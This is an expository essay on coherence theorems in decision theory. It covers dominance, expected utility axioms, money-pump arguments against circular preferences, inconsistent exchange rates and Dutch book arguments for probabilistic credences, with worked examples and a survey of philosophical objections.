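# Coherence theorems and the dominated-strategy argument for expected utility

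## What a dominated strategy is and what a coherence theorem claims

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The chooser gives each possible result a number for how much they want it, averages the numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and takes the option with the highest average. Many other rules are possible, and defenders of this one use mathematical results called coherence theorems to argue that a sensible person should follow it. Each theorem links some kind of inconsistency, in preferences, in degrees of belief or in the way someone learns from evidence, to a penalty. The penalty is typically a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that some other available plan equals or beats however the world turns out.

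### Acts, states and utilities

A street vendor who already owns an awning has to stock her stall tonight for tomorrow and does not know whether it will rain. A *state* is a way the world might be, specified in every respect that matters to the decision. Here the two states are rain and no rain. An *act* is something she can choose, and an *outcome* is what she gets from a given act in a given state. The numbers below are her *utilities*, which measure how much she wants each outcome.

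| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 2 |
| Umbrellas from a dearer supplier | 9 | 1 |
| Ice cream, awning up | 1 | 8 |
| Ice cream, awning left at home | 0 | 8 |

The more expensive umbrellas are *strictly dominated* because the cheaper ones leave her better off in either weather. Leaving the awning at home is only *weakly dominated*, because the awning makes no difference on a dry day and saves her one unit on a wet one. "Dominated" without a qualifier covers both cases and means that another available act is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The two remaining acts are undominated, since each is better than the other in one kind of weather. Whether an act is dominated depends on what else she could do. If the cheap supplier closes, the more expensive umbrellas are no longer dominated.

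To choose between umbrellas and ice cream, she now needs probabilities. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.3. An act's *expected utility* is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. For umbrellas that is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and for ice cream under the awning it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.9. She should sell ice cream, but would switch to umbrellas if her probability of rain rose above 0.4, where both acts have an expected utility of 5.2.

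The more expensive umbrellas have an expected utility exactly one unit lower than the cheaper ones at every probability of rain, so nobody who maximises expected utility buys them. Leaving the awning at home lowers expected utility by one unit times the probability of rain. A vendor who gave rain a probability of zero would therefore rate the two ice-cream acts as equal, and could pick the dominated one while still maximising expected utility. This can't happen if her *prior* (the probabilities she starts from, before any observation) has *full support*, which means that it gives no state a probability of zero.

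Utility numbers represent a person's preferences, not amounts of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual method for deriving them with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She is offered a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.

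The choice of act must not make any of the states more or less likely. The encyclopedia gives the example of an agent who enjoys smoking and wonders whether to quit. If she lists the states by how long she will live, smoking seems better in every column, because for any given lifespan she would rather smoke than not. But smoking changes how long she is likely to live, so this comparison doesn't show that she should smoke. She needs states that her choice does not affect, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke.

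Many decisions also come with a chance to learn something first. If the vendor hears a weather forecast before she stocks the stall, she chooses a *strategy* (statisticians say *procedure*), which is a plan for what to do after each possible observation. With two forecasts and two acts, she has four strategies: always stock umbrellas, always stock ice cream, follow the forecast, or go against it. Dominance works for strategies as it does for single acts.

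### The form of the theorems

According to the Arbital entry *Coherence theorems*, these theorems generally say that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way X, or else the agent suffers some penalty Y. (An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.) For example, X might be having no circular preferences, and Y might be paying a penny to end up with exactly what one had before. It follows that if no other strategy dominates an agent's strategy, an observer can describe the agent as having consistent preferences, probabilities, or whatever else the particular theorem concerns.

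An agent is "viewable" as an expected utility maximiser because of what it does, so the theorem would hold even of someone who had never heard of utility. The theorem also leaves open what the agent ought to want. Three options can be strictly ranked from best to worst in six ways. Any of these rankings keeps an agent from paying to go in a circle, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

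The theorems also differ from the stories that popularise them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the best-known informal introduction, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) works through a series of losing trades and concedes in a footnote that they are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". A losing trade shows that one agent does badly when facing one set of offers, but a theorem has to cover every agent with the given inconsistency. It also has to state its assumptions about the offers and the agent's willingness to accept them.

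### Four axioms, and a theorem that does not mention dominance

The most famous result in the subject has a different form. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, considered preferences over lotteries, that is, over gambles whose probabilities the chooser knows. They laid down four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
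- **Independence.** A preference between two lotteries does not change when each is mixed, with the same probability, with the same third lottery. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea on heads, five pounds on tails" to "coffee on heads, five pounds on tails".
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B.

Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people deny this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Whether completeness is plausible depends on what we mean by a preference. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the axiom holds almost automatically, since a person who must choose will choose something. But most philosophers take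 a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, and it is doubtful that anyone must judge whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Their result is a *representation theorem*, which shows that preferences that obey certain axioms can be described in a certain way.

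Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), did not take probabilities as given. His agent has preferences over acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state, as in the vendor's table. From six axioms on those preferences, he derived a utility function and a unique set of probabilities for the states. Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones, such as an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

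Neither theorem involves losses. Suppose someone violates the independence axiom. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, no utility function fits her preferences, but she may reply that she never wanted one. To persuade her, a critic has to appeal to something she already cares about. A dominance argument is meant to do this by showing her another available strategy that, by her own preferences, does at least as well in every state and better in some. Each axiom needs its own dominance argument, and each argument needs its own premises, such as that the agent will pay a little to get what she prefers.

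Arbital lists four results as coherence theorems. Two involve dominance or a sure loss: Abraham Wald's theorem about statistical procedures, and the Dutch book argument, in which a bookmaker exploits someone whose betting odds break the rules of probability. The other two, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Cox's theorem, involve neither. Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief that don't depend on the order of the evidence can, given some further assumptions, be translated into probabilities. Here "coherence theorem" will mean only a result that includes a penalty, such as dominance or a sure loss. Philosophers still argue about whether any such result leads all the way to expected utility, including completeness.

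### Choosing along a tree

Most of the penalties in this literature arise over a series of choices, which a *decision tree* displays better than a table. The tree starts from a first choice and branches at every later choice and chance event until it reaches the outcomes.

The stock example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the island of the sirens. He can have the crew tie him to the mast and get home somewhat humiliated, or he can sail free and later choose between staying on the island forever and sailing home with his dignity intact. Suppose he now values getting home with his dignity intact at 10, getting home humiliated at 8, and life on the island at 0. He knows that hearing the sirens' song will change his preferences so that he wants to stay.

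A *naive* chooser assumes he can follow any path through the tree. Naive Ulysses aims for the 10, sails unbound, and ends up with 0. A *sophisticated* chooser uses *backward induction*. Starting at the last choice and working back to the first, he predicts what he will do, rules out the branches he will not take, and chooses among the rest. Sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he will stay with the sirens if he sails unbound, so that option is worth 0 to him, and he has himself tied to the mast, which is worth 8.

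*Resolute* choice means choosing the best plan at the start and carrying it out, even if one would otherwise prefer to depart from it later. Its defenders, among them Edward McClennen, mostly have in mind agents who break the independence axiom, not agents like Ulysses, whose preferences the sirens overturn. An agent who breaks the axiom may like a plan before a coin lands and want to abandon it afterwards, and she can lose money by switching. Keeping to the plan lets her avoid that loss without giving up her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this defence. If she values honouring a plan, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes, where it will show up in her preferences. If she does not, it is hard to see what it means for her to choose against everything she prefers at the time.

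The dispute matters for coherence theorems because it decides which strategies count as available. Ulysses gets 8 by having himself tied to the mast, and the plan "sail free, then keep going" would have given him 10. His precaution is a dominated strategy if that plan counts as available, but it is the best he can do if the plan is excluded because he would never carry it through. Peter Hammond's argument for expected utility and Brian Skyrms's argument for updating by Bayes's theorem both assume a sophisticated chooser. By both arguments, she is at fault when she ends up with less than she would have had if her preferences, or her rule for learning, had led her to choose differently later. A critic can accept the mathematics and still question whether a strategy that this agent will not follow was available to her.

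### Where the argument came from

The betting version is the oldest. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) proposed measuring degrees of belief by the odds at which a person would bet, and gave axioms from which the laws of probability follow. *The next swan*, an essay on his philosophy, quotes his warning that someone with incoherent degrees of belief could have "a book made against him by a cunning better". Bruno de Finetti gave a similar argument in Italian. Wald brought dominance into statistics with his complete class theorem, which shows that, roughly, any statistical procedure that no other dominates is one that some Bayesian could have used.

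The general form of the claim is much more recent and comes from people thinking about artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, remarked that a machine that developed in some complicated way need not obey anybody's axioms, and that it is "a much stronger argument" to show that breaking them makes an agent use up resources with no benefit by its own lights. He called such losses vulnerabilities and asserted that an agent with none of them must behave as a rational economic agent. The talk works through only circular preferences and leaves the full theorem to a paper. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay widened the claim to a family of theorems that point to probabilities and expected utility, but for the step to expected utility he deferred to Wald's theorem, which he admitted he could not reduce to a simple demonstration. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will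 AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with inspiring the argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, distinguished two ways to read the theorems. On the shallower reading, they are advice to use probabilities and expected utilities, because otherwise you will be incoherent, and that is bad. On the reading he thought deeper, they state that for every decision procedure and statistical tool, a given incoherence corresponds to a given dominated strategy, whether or not anyone minds or has the computing power to do better.

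## Circular preferences and inconsistent rates of exchange

Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the three toppings fits these preferences, and no utilities do either, because the utility of onions would have to be higher than itself. She may reply that her preferences don't have to fit a ranking.

People can form such a cycle for sensible reasons. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of this kind of argument, opens with an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor at a salary of $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He thinks one step up in rank is worth giving up $500, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in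 rank.

### The money pump

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky starts the pizza eater off with a slice of mushroom pizza and a penny. She then gets three offers:

1. She can pay the penny to swap mushroom for pineapple. She prefers pineapple, so she pays.
2. She can swap pineapple for onion at no charge, and does.
3. She can swap onion for mushroom at no charge, and does.

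She now has the slice she started with and no penny. If she had refused every offer, she would still have both. Nothing here depends on an unknown fact, so there is only one state to consider. Refusing is better in that state, so her strategy is strictly dominated.

The argument works only if the agent cares at least a penny's worth about pineapple and prefers having the penny to not having it. If her tastes in pizza are too weak, the argument can use a stronger preference, such as not wanting her house to burn down. The penny can also stand for the time she spends swapping slices. In Omohundro's version, the agent prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, so she wastes her time on taxi rides even though nobody is trying to exploit her.

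Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has turned the story into a theorem with a short proof. Let A(v, w) be the amount an agent in situation v would pay to move to situation w, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to move. A *money pump* is a sequence of situations that ends where it began and along which the agent's payments add up to more than zero. Shah proves that if an agent has no money pump, and A(u, v) and A(v, w) are both positive, then A(w, u) is negative.

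To prove this, suppose A(w, u) were zero or more. Then the agent could go from u to v to w and back to u, and the three payments would add up to more than zero. This would be a money pump, which contradicts the assumption. Adding up the payments in the same way rules out longer cycles.

Shah pointed out several assumptions in this set-up. The function A has a value for every pair of situations, which builds in a form of completeness, and its values don't change over time. One might also doubt that anybody will come along to run the pump. The set-up also assumes that the agent makes each move at its stated price without considering later offers. The conclusion is weaker than a full ranking. An agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still pay to go from u to v and from v to w, yet demand money to go straight from u to w.

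### Trades that no price can explain

Circular preferences are a fault in how an agent ranks options. An agent can also be inconsistent about *how much* of one thing she will give up for another, as in Yudkowsky's example of Alice, who trades apples and oranges.

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts with | 8 | 1 |
| She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| She gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
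| She gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that an orange is worth some fixed number of apples to Alice. The first trade makes sense only if that number is at least 4, the second only if it is at most 2, and the third only if it is at most 3. No number satisfies all three conditions. Alice has also lost three apples and gained nothing, so as long as she wants apples, she would have done better not to trade.

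The connection between the missing price and the lost apples is quite general. Write each trade as a list of changes, one for each good, so that Alice's trades are (−8, +2), (+2, −1) and (+3, −1). For any finite list of accepted trades, exactly one of the following is true:

- There are positive prices, one for each good, at which every trade brings in at least as much value as it gives up.
- There is some combination of the trades, each taken in an amount of zero or more, that is a pure loss, meaning that no good increases and at least one decreases.

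The two cases can't both be true. At the prices in the first case, no trade loses value, so no combination of trades does either, but a pure loss has a negative value at any positive prices. A variant of Farkas's lemma, a 1902 theorem about linear inequalities, shows that one of the two must be true. Each combination of trades can be represented as a point in space. If none of these points is a pure loss, a flat surface through the origin separates them from the pure losses, and the tilt of the surface gives the prices. Financial economists use the same mathematics to show that a market offers no arbitrage (a profit without risk) exactly when some set of positive weights on the possible states accounts for the price of every security.

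Yudkowsky makes the slightly different claim that if no relative values fit Alice's trades, some other strategy would have left her with "strictly more fruit across all categories". He explains that he means more of some fruits and no less of the others. Nobody could prove more than that, since Alice can't gain plums if nobody offers her any. But the claim can fail when trades come in fixed sizes, because the combination of trades that produces a pure loss may require different amounts.

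Suppose that Alice makes only the first and third trades and finishes with 3 apples and 2 oranges. No single price for an orange is consistent with both trades, since it would have to be at least 4 apples for the first and at most 3 for the third. If she can accept each offer only once and only in full, she could instead have kept her 8 apples and 1 orange, made only the first trade and had 3 oranges and no apples, or made only the third and had 11 apples and no oranges. None of these alternatives gives her at least 3 apples and at least 2 oranges, so her strategy isn't dominated, even though her prices are inconsistent.

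The lemma does supply a pure loss here, but it consists of the first trade once and the third trade *twice*, which together leave her two apples short. If she could have taken any fraction of a trade, she could have swapped only 4 apples for 1 orange and had 4 apples and 2 oranges, one apple more than she ended up with. An agent whose accepted trades fit no prices can always reduce them in the proportions that make up the pure loss, and will end up with more of at least one good and no less of any other. So Yudkowsky's claim is true when trades are divisible but can fail when they are all-or-nothing.

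### A hospital with a fixed budget

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a case where many people object to naming a price at all. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as he can. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives. A liver transplant for a boy called Johnny costs $1 million and will save one. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and will save an expected hundred lives.

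If Robert buys the liver and turns down the dialysis machine, he could swap the liver for the machine, save two more people and have $900,000 left over. To rule out all such swaps, he has to fund every option below some cost per life and reject every option above it. An observer can then describe him as putting a consistent dollar value on a life, even if he has no such number in mind. If he funds everything under $500,000 per life and rejects everything over $600,000, and no options fall in between, $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

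He also doesn't have to value all lives equally. He might value one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, and so move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. But if he elsewhere gives up saving one child to save two old people, his rates of exchange between children and old people are inconsistent, as Alice's were between oranges and apples.

Indivisible options are a problem here too, because Robert's best choice may not fit any single price per life. Yudkowsky notes that Robert can't buy something that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, although $2,000 a life is an excellent rate, because he doesn't have the money. Or he may have only $4 million left when the next-best option saves fifteen lives for $5 million, so he settles for one that saves eight for $4 million. Yudkowsky thinks the main conclusion still holds, since Robert buys the best options he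 can afford, but it does not always hold. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three options, one that saves seven lives for $6 million and two that each save five lives for $5 million. He saves the most people by funding the two smaller options, at $1 million a life, and turning down the larger one, at about $857,000 a life. No price per life fits that choice, even though it is the right one. A consistent price is guaranteed only if he can fund options in part, though it will be a good approximation when every option is small compared with his budget.

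Robert comes from a psychology experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), a paper on "sacred values", which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to trade against ordinary goods. In one of the paper's five studies, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert's decision. In some versions he faced a "taboo" trade-off between Johnny's life and $1 million for other hospital needs. In others he faced a "tragic" trade-off between Johnny's life and something else that people hold sacred. Taboo trade-offs provoked moral outrage and what the researchers call moral cleansing, in which people reaffirm the slighted value. Most people were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

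The anger is evidence about how people judge someone who openly weighs lives against money. It does not show that a hospital can avoid weighing them, because the other things Robert could buy with the million also save lives. Tetlock and colleagues caution that when a community declares a value infinite, its members' choices may suggest otherwise. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

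### An agent who sees the pump coming

The pizza eater considered each offer as if it were the last. If she knows all three in advance, she can use backward induction. At the third offer she would swap onion for mushroom, so accepting the second would leave her with mushroom and no penny. She prefers to keep the pineapple, so she pays her penny for it and refuses the second offer. The money pump fails because she ends up with something she wanted more than the mushroom slice and the penny.

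If an agent with circular preferences loses money only because the later offers were kept secret from her, the loss is no evidence against her preferences, since anyone can lose money to somebody who knows more. Many philosophers therefore believed for some years that money pumps work only on short-sighted agents.

Wlodek Rabinowicz thought that agents who look ahead could avoid money pumps, until he found a pump that works on them. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the exploiter makes offers over three rounds, charges a penny for each swap, and repeats any offer the agent refuses. We assume that the agent cares enough about toppings that a few pennies never change her mind.

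In the last round she will accept whatever swap is on offer, since nothing comes after it. Suppose she has made the first swap and holds pineapple. If she accepts the second, she will finish with mushroom, three pennies down. If she refuses it, the exploiter will make the same offer again in the last round, and she will finish with onion, two pennies down. She prefers mushroom to onion even at the extra penny, so she accepts. If she instead refuses the first offer, the same reasoning will lead her to accept the next two and finish with onion, two pennies down. So she accepts the first offer as well, and pays three pennies to get back the slice she started with. She foresees all of this, but refusing an offer would only leave her one step further back in the cycle when the offers run out.

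This argument has a gap. To work out what would happen if she refused the first offer, she has to assume that she would choose rationally afterwards. But if refusing is irrational, doing so would give her a reason to doubt that assumption. Gustafsson develops this objection by supposing that she predicts some foolish choices on branches she could reach only by a mistake. With the right predictions of this kind, rationality requires her to refuse the first trade, so the money pump fails.

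Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, close the gap with a different series of offers. The agent again starts with a slice of mushroom pizza, and accepting any offer ends the series.

1. She can pay a penny to keep her mushroom slice.
2. If she declines, she can swap mushroom for onion.
3. If she declines that too, she can swap mushroom for pineapple.

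She would take the pineapple at the third offer. Declining the second offer would therefore leave her with pineapple, so she would take the onion instead. Declining the first would then leave her with onion, and she prefers mushroom, even at the cost of a penny. So she pays a penny for the slice she already had, although she could have kept it for nothing by declining all three offers.

This pump assumes only that she will be rational, and expects to be, at points she can reach by rational choices. Suppose it were rational to decline the first offer. Then she would still be rational at the second. If it were rational to decline that one too, she would go on to take the pineapple. But she prefers the onion to the pineapple, so declining the onion would be irrational, and she must take it. Yet she would rather pay a penny and keep the mushroom than end up with the onion, so it was irrational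 to decline the first offer.

The agent's loss can be large. Suppose that each preference in the cycle holds even when the preferred option costs one cent more, however much money is already at stake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long series of offers, the first of which lets her keep the original option for $1,000,000.02. If she declines, she is offered the next option in the cycle for one cent less, and so on down to a last offer that costs one cent. Working backwards, she finds each offer better than what will happen if she declines it, so she accepts the first offer and pays the million dollars.

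Other pumps avoid backward induction altogether. In John Cantwell's, the agent first chooses between three branches. One offers onion for nothing or mushroom for a penny, another offers pineapple for nothing or onion for a penny, and the last offers mushroom for nothing or pineapple for a penny. Whichever branch she takes, she pays a penny for a topping that another branch offered free. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this is a poor way to exploit her, since she may finish with a topping she likes better than the one she came with. That matters for showing that she can be exploited, but for dominance it is enough that another available plan would have given her the same slice and a penny more. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had already constructed a case of this sort, in which the agent looks ahead and passes up free money.

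These arguments do not rule out a resolute chooser. If she plans to end up with onion and keeps to the plan, nobody can pump her. Rabinowicz accepts this, but thinks such self-control is a useful ability that rationality does not require. He also doubts that being vulnerable to pumps proves her preferences irrational. Consider a couple who share their money. The wife prefers pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and the husband prefers onion to pineapple. By trading with the wife, then the husband, then the wife again, an exploiter can take them round the whole circle for a fee, though neither has circular preferences or has made a mistake. A person whose choices at different times are poorly coordinated may be in a similar position.

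Gustafsson draws the opposite conclusion. He criticises the cycle in the pizza eater's preferences, which is what stops her from declining the offers. He can accept that she may be unable to count on herself to decline three in a row, and that paying the penny is then the best she can do. His argument still needs premises beyond the mathematics. One is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which the resolute chooser denies. Another is that preferences are irrational if they would force a sure loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He needs completeness to defend transitivity, independence and continuity, but not to rule out cycles.

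### Whether the loss counts as a loss

All of these arguments assume that losing the penny is bad. Katja Grace, who also writes about AI, asks why the agent herself should think so, since she lost it through a series of swaps and regarded each one as an improvement. If the loss is equivalent to a series of improvements, why should she change her preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements?

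Grace extends the point to an agent who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. This agent then values $1 and $2 equally, because each is as good as the apple. Repeating the step makes any sum as good as any other, and so is anything money can buy. An agent who is indifferent between everything has no more reason to become more consistent than to become less so. Grace adds that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to regard themselves as indifferent between everything, and that they tend to become more consistent over time. She would like an explanation of why they do.

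Her argument links the agent's comparisons into a chain to compare the first option with the last. This is valid only if the preferences are transitive, and the pizza eater's are not. In a direct comparison, she prefers a mushroom slice and a penny to a mushroom slice alone, and the dominance argument uses only this preference. She can't use the chain to override it, since the same method would show that any topping is better than itself.

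She has a better reply. Whichever topping she ends up with, she would have preferred another, so she can ask why the outcome without the penny should be singled out. One answer is a rule Gustafsson discusses for choosing from a cycle, which excludes an option if another available option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. She prefers mushroom without the penny only to onion, and she prefers mushroom with the penny to both, so the rule excludes mushroom without the penny. It doesn't exclude any of the three slices with the penny. By this rule, then, she should never choose the outcome of the pump, and her circular preferences are enough to show it. The pump is no threat to an agent who rejects the rule or doesn't mind losing the penny, but it wasn't designed for such an agent.

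## Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability

Someone whose preferences are consistent, unlike those of the pizza eater and Alice, can still have inconsistent beliefs about what is likely. Suppose we ask Ben about each side of a coin separately, and he gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails a probability of 0.7 (numbers from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*), although the coin can't land any other way. By the standard rules of probability, the two numbers should add up to 1, but Ben may not accept a rule just because it is in a textbook.

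Philosophers call a person's degrees of belief *credences*. Under the rules of probability, every credence must lie between 0 and 1, and something certain to happen must have a credence of 1. If two events can't both happen, the credence that one or the other will happen must equal the sum of their separate credences.

### Tickets on a coin

One ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and another pays $1 on tails. We assume for now that Ben will buy or sell any number of these tickets at a price equal to his credence. A bookmaker sells him one of each, for 60 and 70 cents. Ben has spent $1.30 and exactly one ticket wins, so he loses 30 cents however the coin lands. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the person but together certain to lose money, is a *Dutch book*. Buying both tickets is strictly dominated by buying neither, which would have left Ben 30 cents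 better off in either state. If his credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from him for 90 cents and collected $1 however the coin landed.

Breaking the other rules also guarantees a loss. Someone with a credence of 1.1 will pay $1.10 for a ticket that can't return more than $1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in something that is certain to be true will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1.

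Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem covers every violation of the rules. Suppose each event in a finite list has a ticket price. If no probability function (an assignment of numbers that obeys the rules) yields those prices, then some set of bets at those prices loses money in every state. Conversely, if the prices do come from a probability function, no finite set of bets at those prices loses money in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the converse to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955. The argument needs both results, because if probabilistic prices could also lead to a sure loss, Ben would have no reason to adopt them.

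The proof represents Ben's prices as a point, (0.6, 0.7). Each state is also a point, which lists what the two tickets pay: (1, 0) for heads and (0, 1) for tails. Prices that obey the rules of probability are averages of the state points, weighted by the states' probabilities, so they fill the line between the two points. With more states and more tickets, they fill a solid shape with flat sides. If a person's prices lie outside the shape, a flat surface separates them from it, and the direction at right angles to that surface gives the number of tickets of each kind to trade (a negative number means that the person sells). The person's point lies further along this direction than any state point, so the package costs more than it pays in every state. For Ben the direction is (1, 1), or one ticket of each kind, which costs $1.30 and pays $1.

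The converse is easier to prove. Suppose each ticket's price is a weighted average of what it pays in the various states, with the same weights for every ticket. Then the net result of any package of bets, averaged with those weights, is zero. Numbers that average to zero can't all be negative, so no package loses money in every state.

The same mathematics showed that Alice either has a consistent price for oranges or takes a pure loss. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats de Finetti's theorem about beliefs and the theorem about arbitrage in financial markets as the same theorem, applied to beliefs in one case and prices in the other.

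The theorem rules out only sure losses. Someone can obey the rules of probability and still follow a weakly dominated strategy. The vendor who gave rain a probability of zero, for example, could give away tickets that pay $1 if it rains. The theorem is also restricted to finitely many bets. With infinitely many, a bookmaker can also guarantee a loss for anyone whose credences fail to add up over an infinite list of events. But nobody could place and settle all those bets, and de Finetti and Savage both rejected the infinite version of the addition rule, which forbids giving every whole number the same chance of coming up.

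The size of the sure loss can also measure how incoherent a set of credences is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which examines the probabilities that AI systems state, uses the profit a bookmaker can guarantee for each dollar of total stake. Against Ben, the bookmaker does best by staking half a dollar on each ticket, which earns 15 cents. The same number is the size of the smallest adjustment that makes Ben's prices coherent, which is to lower each of them by 0.15, to 0.45 and 0.55. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a similar measure as a penalty, which is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

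### A book against conditional probabilities

The probability that two things both happen should equal the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Yudkowsky defends this rule with three tickets. Let the events be that it rains tomorrow and that the bus is late:

- A rain ticket costs $0.60 and pays $1 if it rains.
- A conditional ticket costs $0.70 and pays $1 if the bus is late, but the seller refunds the price if it doesn't rain.
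- A joint ticket costs $0.20 and pays $1 if it rains and the bus is late.

The first two prices imply that a joint ticket should cost 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. The bookmaker therefore sells ten of each overpriced ticket and buys ten of the underpriced one.

| Bookmaker's gain in dollars | No rain | Rain, bus on time | Rain, bus late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells ten rain tickets | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Sells ten conditional tickets | 0 | 7 | −3 |
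| Buys ten joint tickets | −2 | −2 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The book works because there are two ways to buy the same thing. If it rains, someone with seven rain tickets and ten conditional tickets collects $7 on the rain tickets. This exactly covers the cost of the conditional tickets and leaves him in the same position as someone with ten joint tickets. If it doesn't rain, both get nothing. The rain and conditional tickets together cost a net $4.20, while the joint tickets cost $2. If the bookmaker sells seven rain tickets instead of ten, he earns this $2.20 difference in all three states.

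All three prices are set before anyone knows whether it will rain, so the book does not yet show how to change one's credences after seeing the rain.

### Why Ben might not trade

Few critics dispute the mathematics. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides each Dutch book argument into three premises, and the theorem and its converse supply only one of them. The other two have to connect credences with bets, and bets with rationality.

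Ben can keep his 30 cents by declining to bet. He may also never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit him, or he may meet one who buys both tickets from him for $1.30, giving him a sure profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls such a pair of bets a "Czech book", and points out that it seems to support an equally good argument for breaking the rules of probability. His solution is to let people accept bets they consider better than fair, as well as fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.45 and 0.55 would then also sell both tickets for $1.30, so coherent people can have the sure gains too, while only incoherent people are open to the sure losses.

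If Ben were forced to post prices and let an opponent decide which side of each bet he takes, it would be prudent to post coherent prices, but he need not believe the numbers he posts. Suppose he has to price a ticket on a formula he knows is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but he can't tell which. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes him to a sure loss, which he might avoid by guessing 0 or 1, but a credence of one half may still fit his evidence best.

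The argument also assumes that Ben will buy and sell at the same price, which is open to doubt. Yudkowsky concedes that this would be a bad idea in real life, because a person eager to trade with you may know something you don't. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of a statistical method, notes that the Dutch book theorems generalise to people with separate buying and selling prices. Such people avoid a sure loss as long as at least one probability function fits between all their buying and selling prices, which is a much weaker requirement. If 0.6 and 0.7 are the lowest prices at which Ben will sell the two tickets, nobody can make a Dutch book against him. If they are the highest prices at which he will buy, he loses 30 cents as before.

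Money also differs from utility. Ben may dread losing a large sum more than he would enjoy winning it. De Finetti therefore kept the stakes small, but Ramsey had already observed that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles". A second problem is that a person may accept each bet on its own but not all of them together. The encyclopedia describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would accept either of two bets that each risk $2 for a chance to win the price of a magazine, but not both, because he might lose both and have to walk home. Paying out in utility would remove the first problem, although this can't be done in practice. To remove the second, we also have to assume that the values of separate bets add up.

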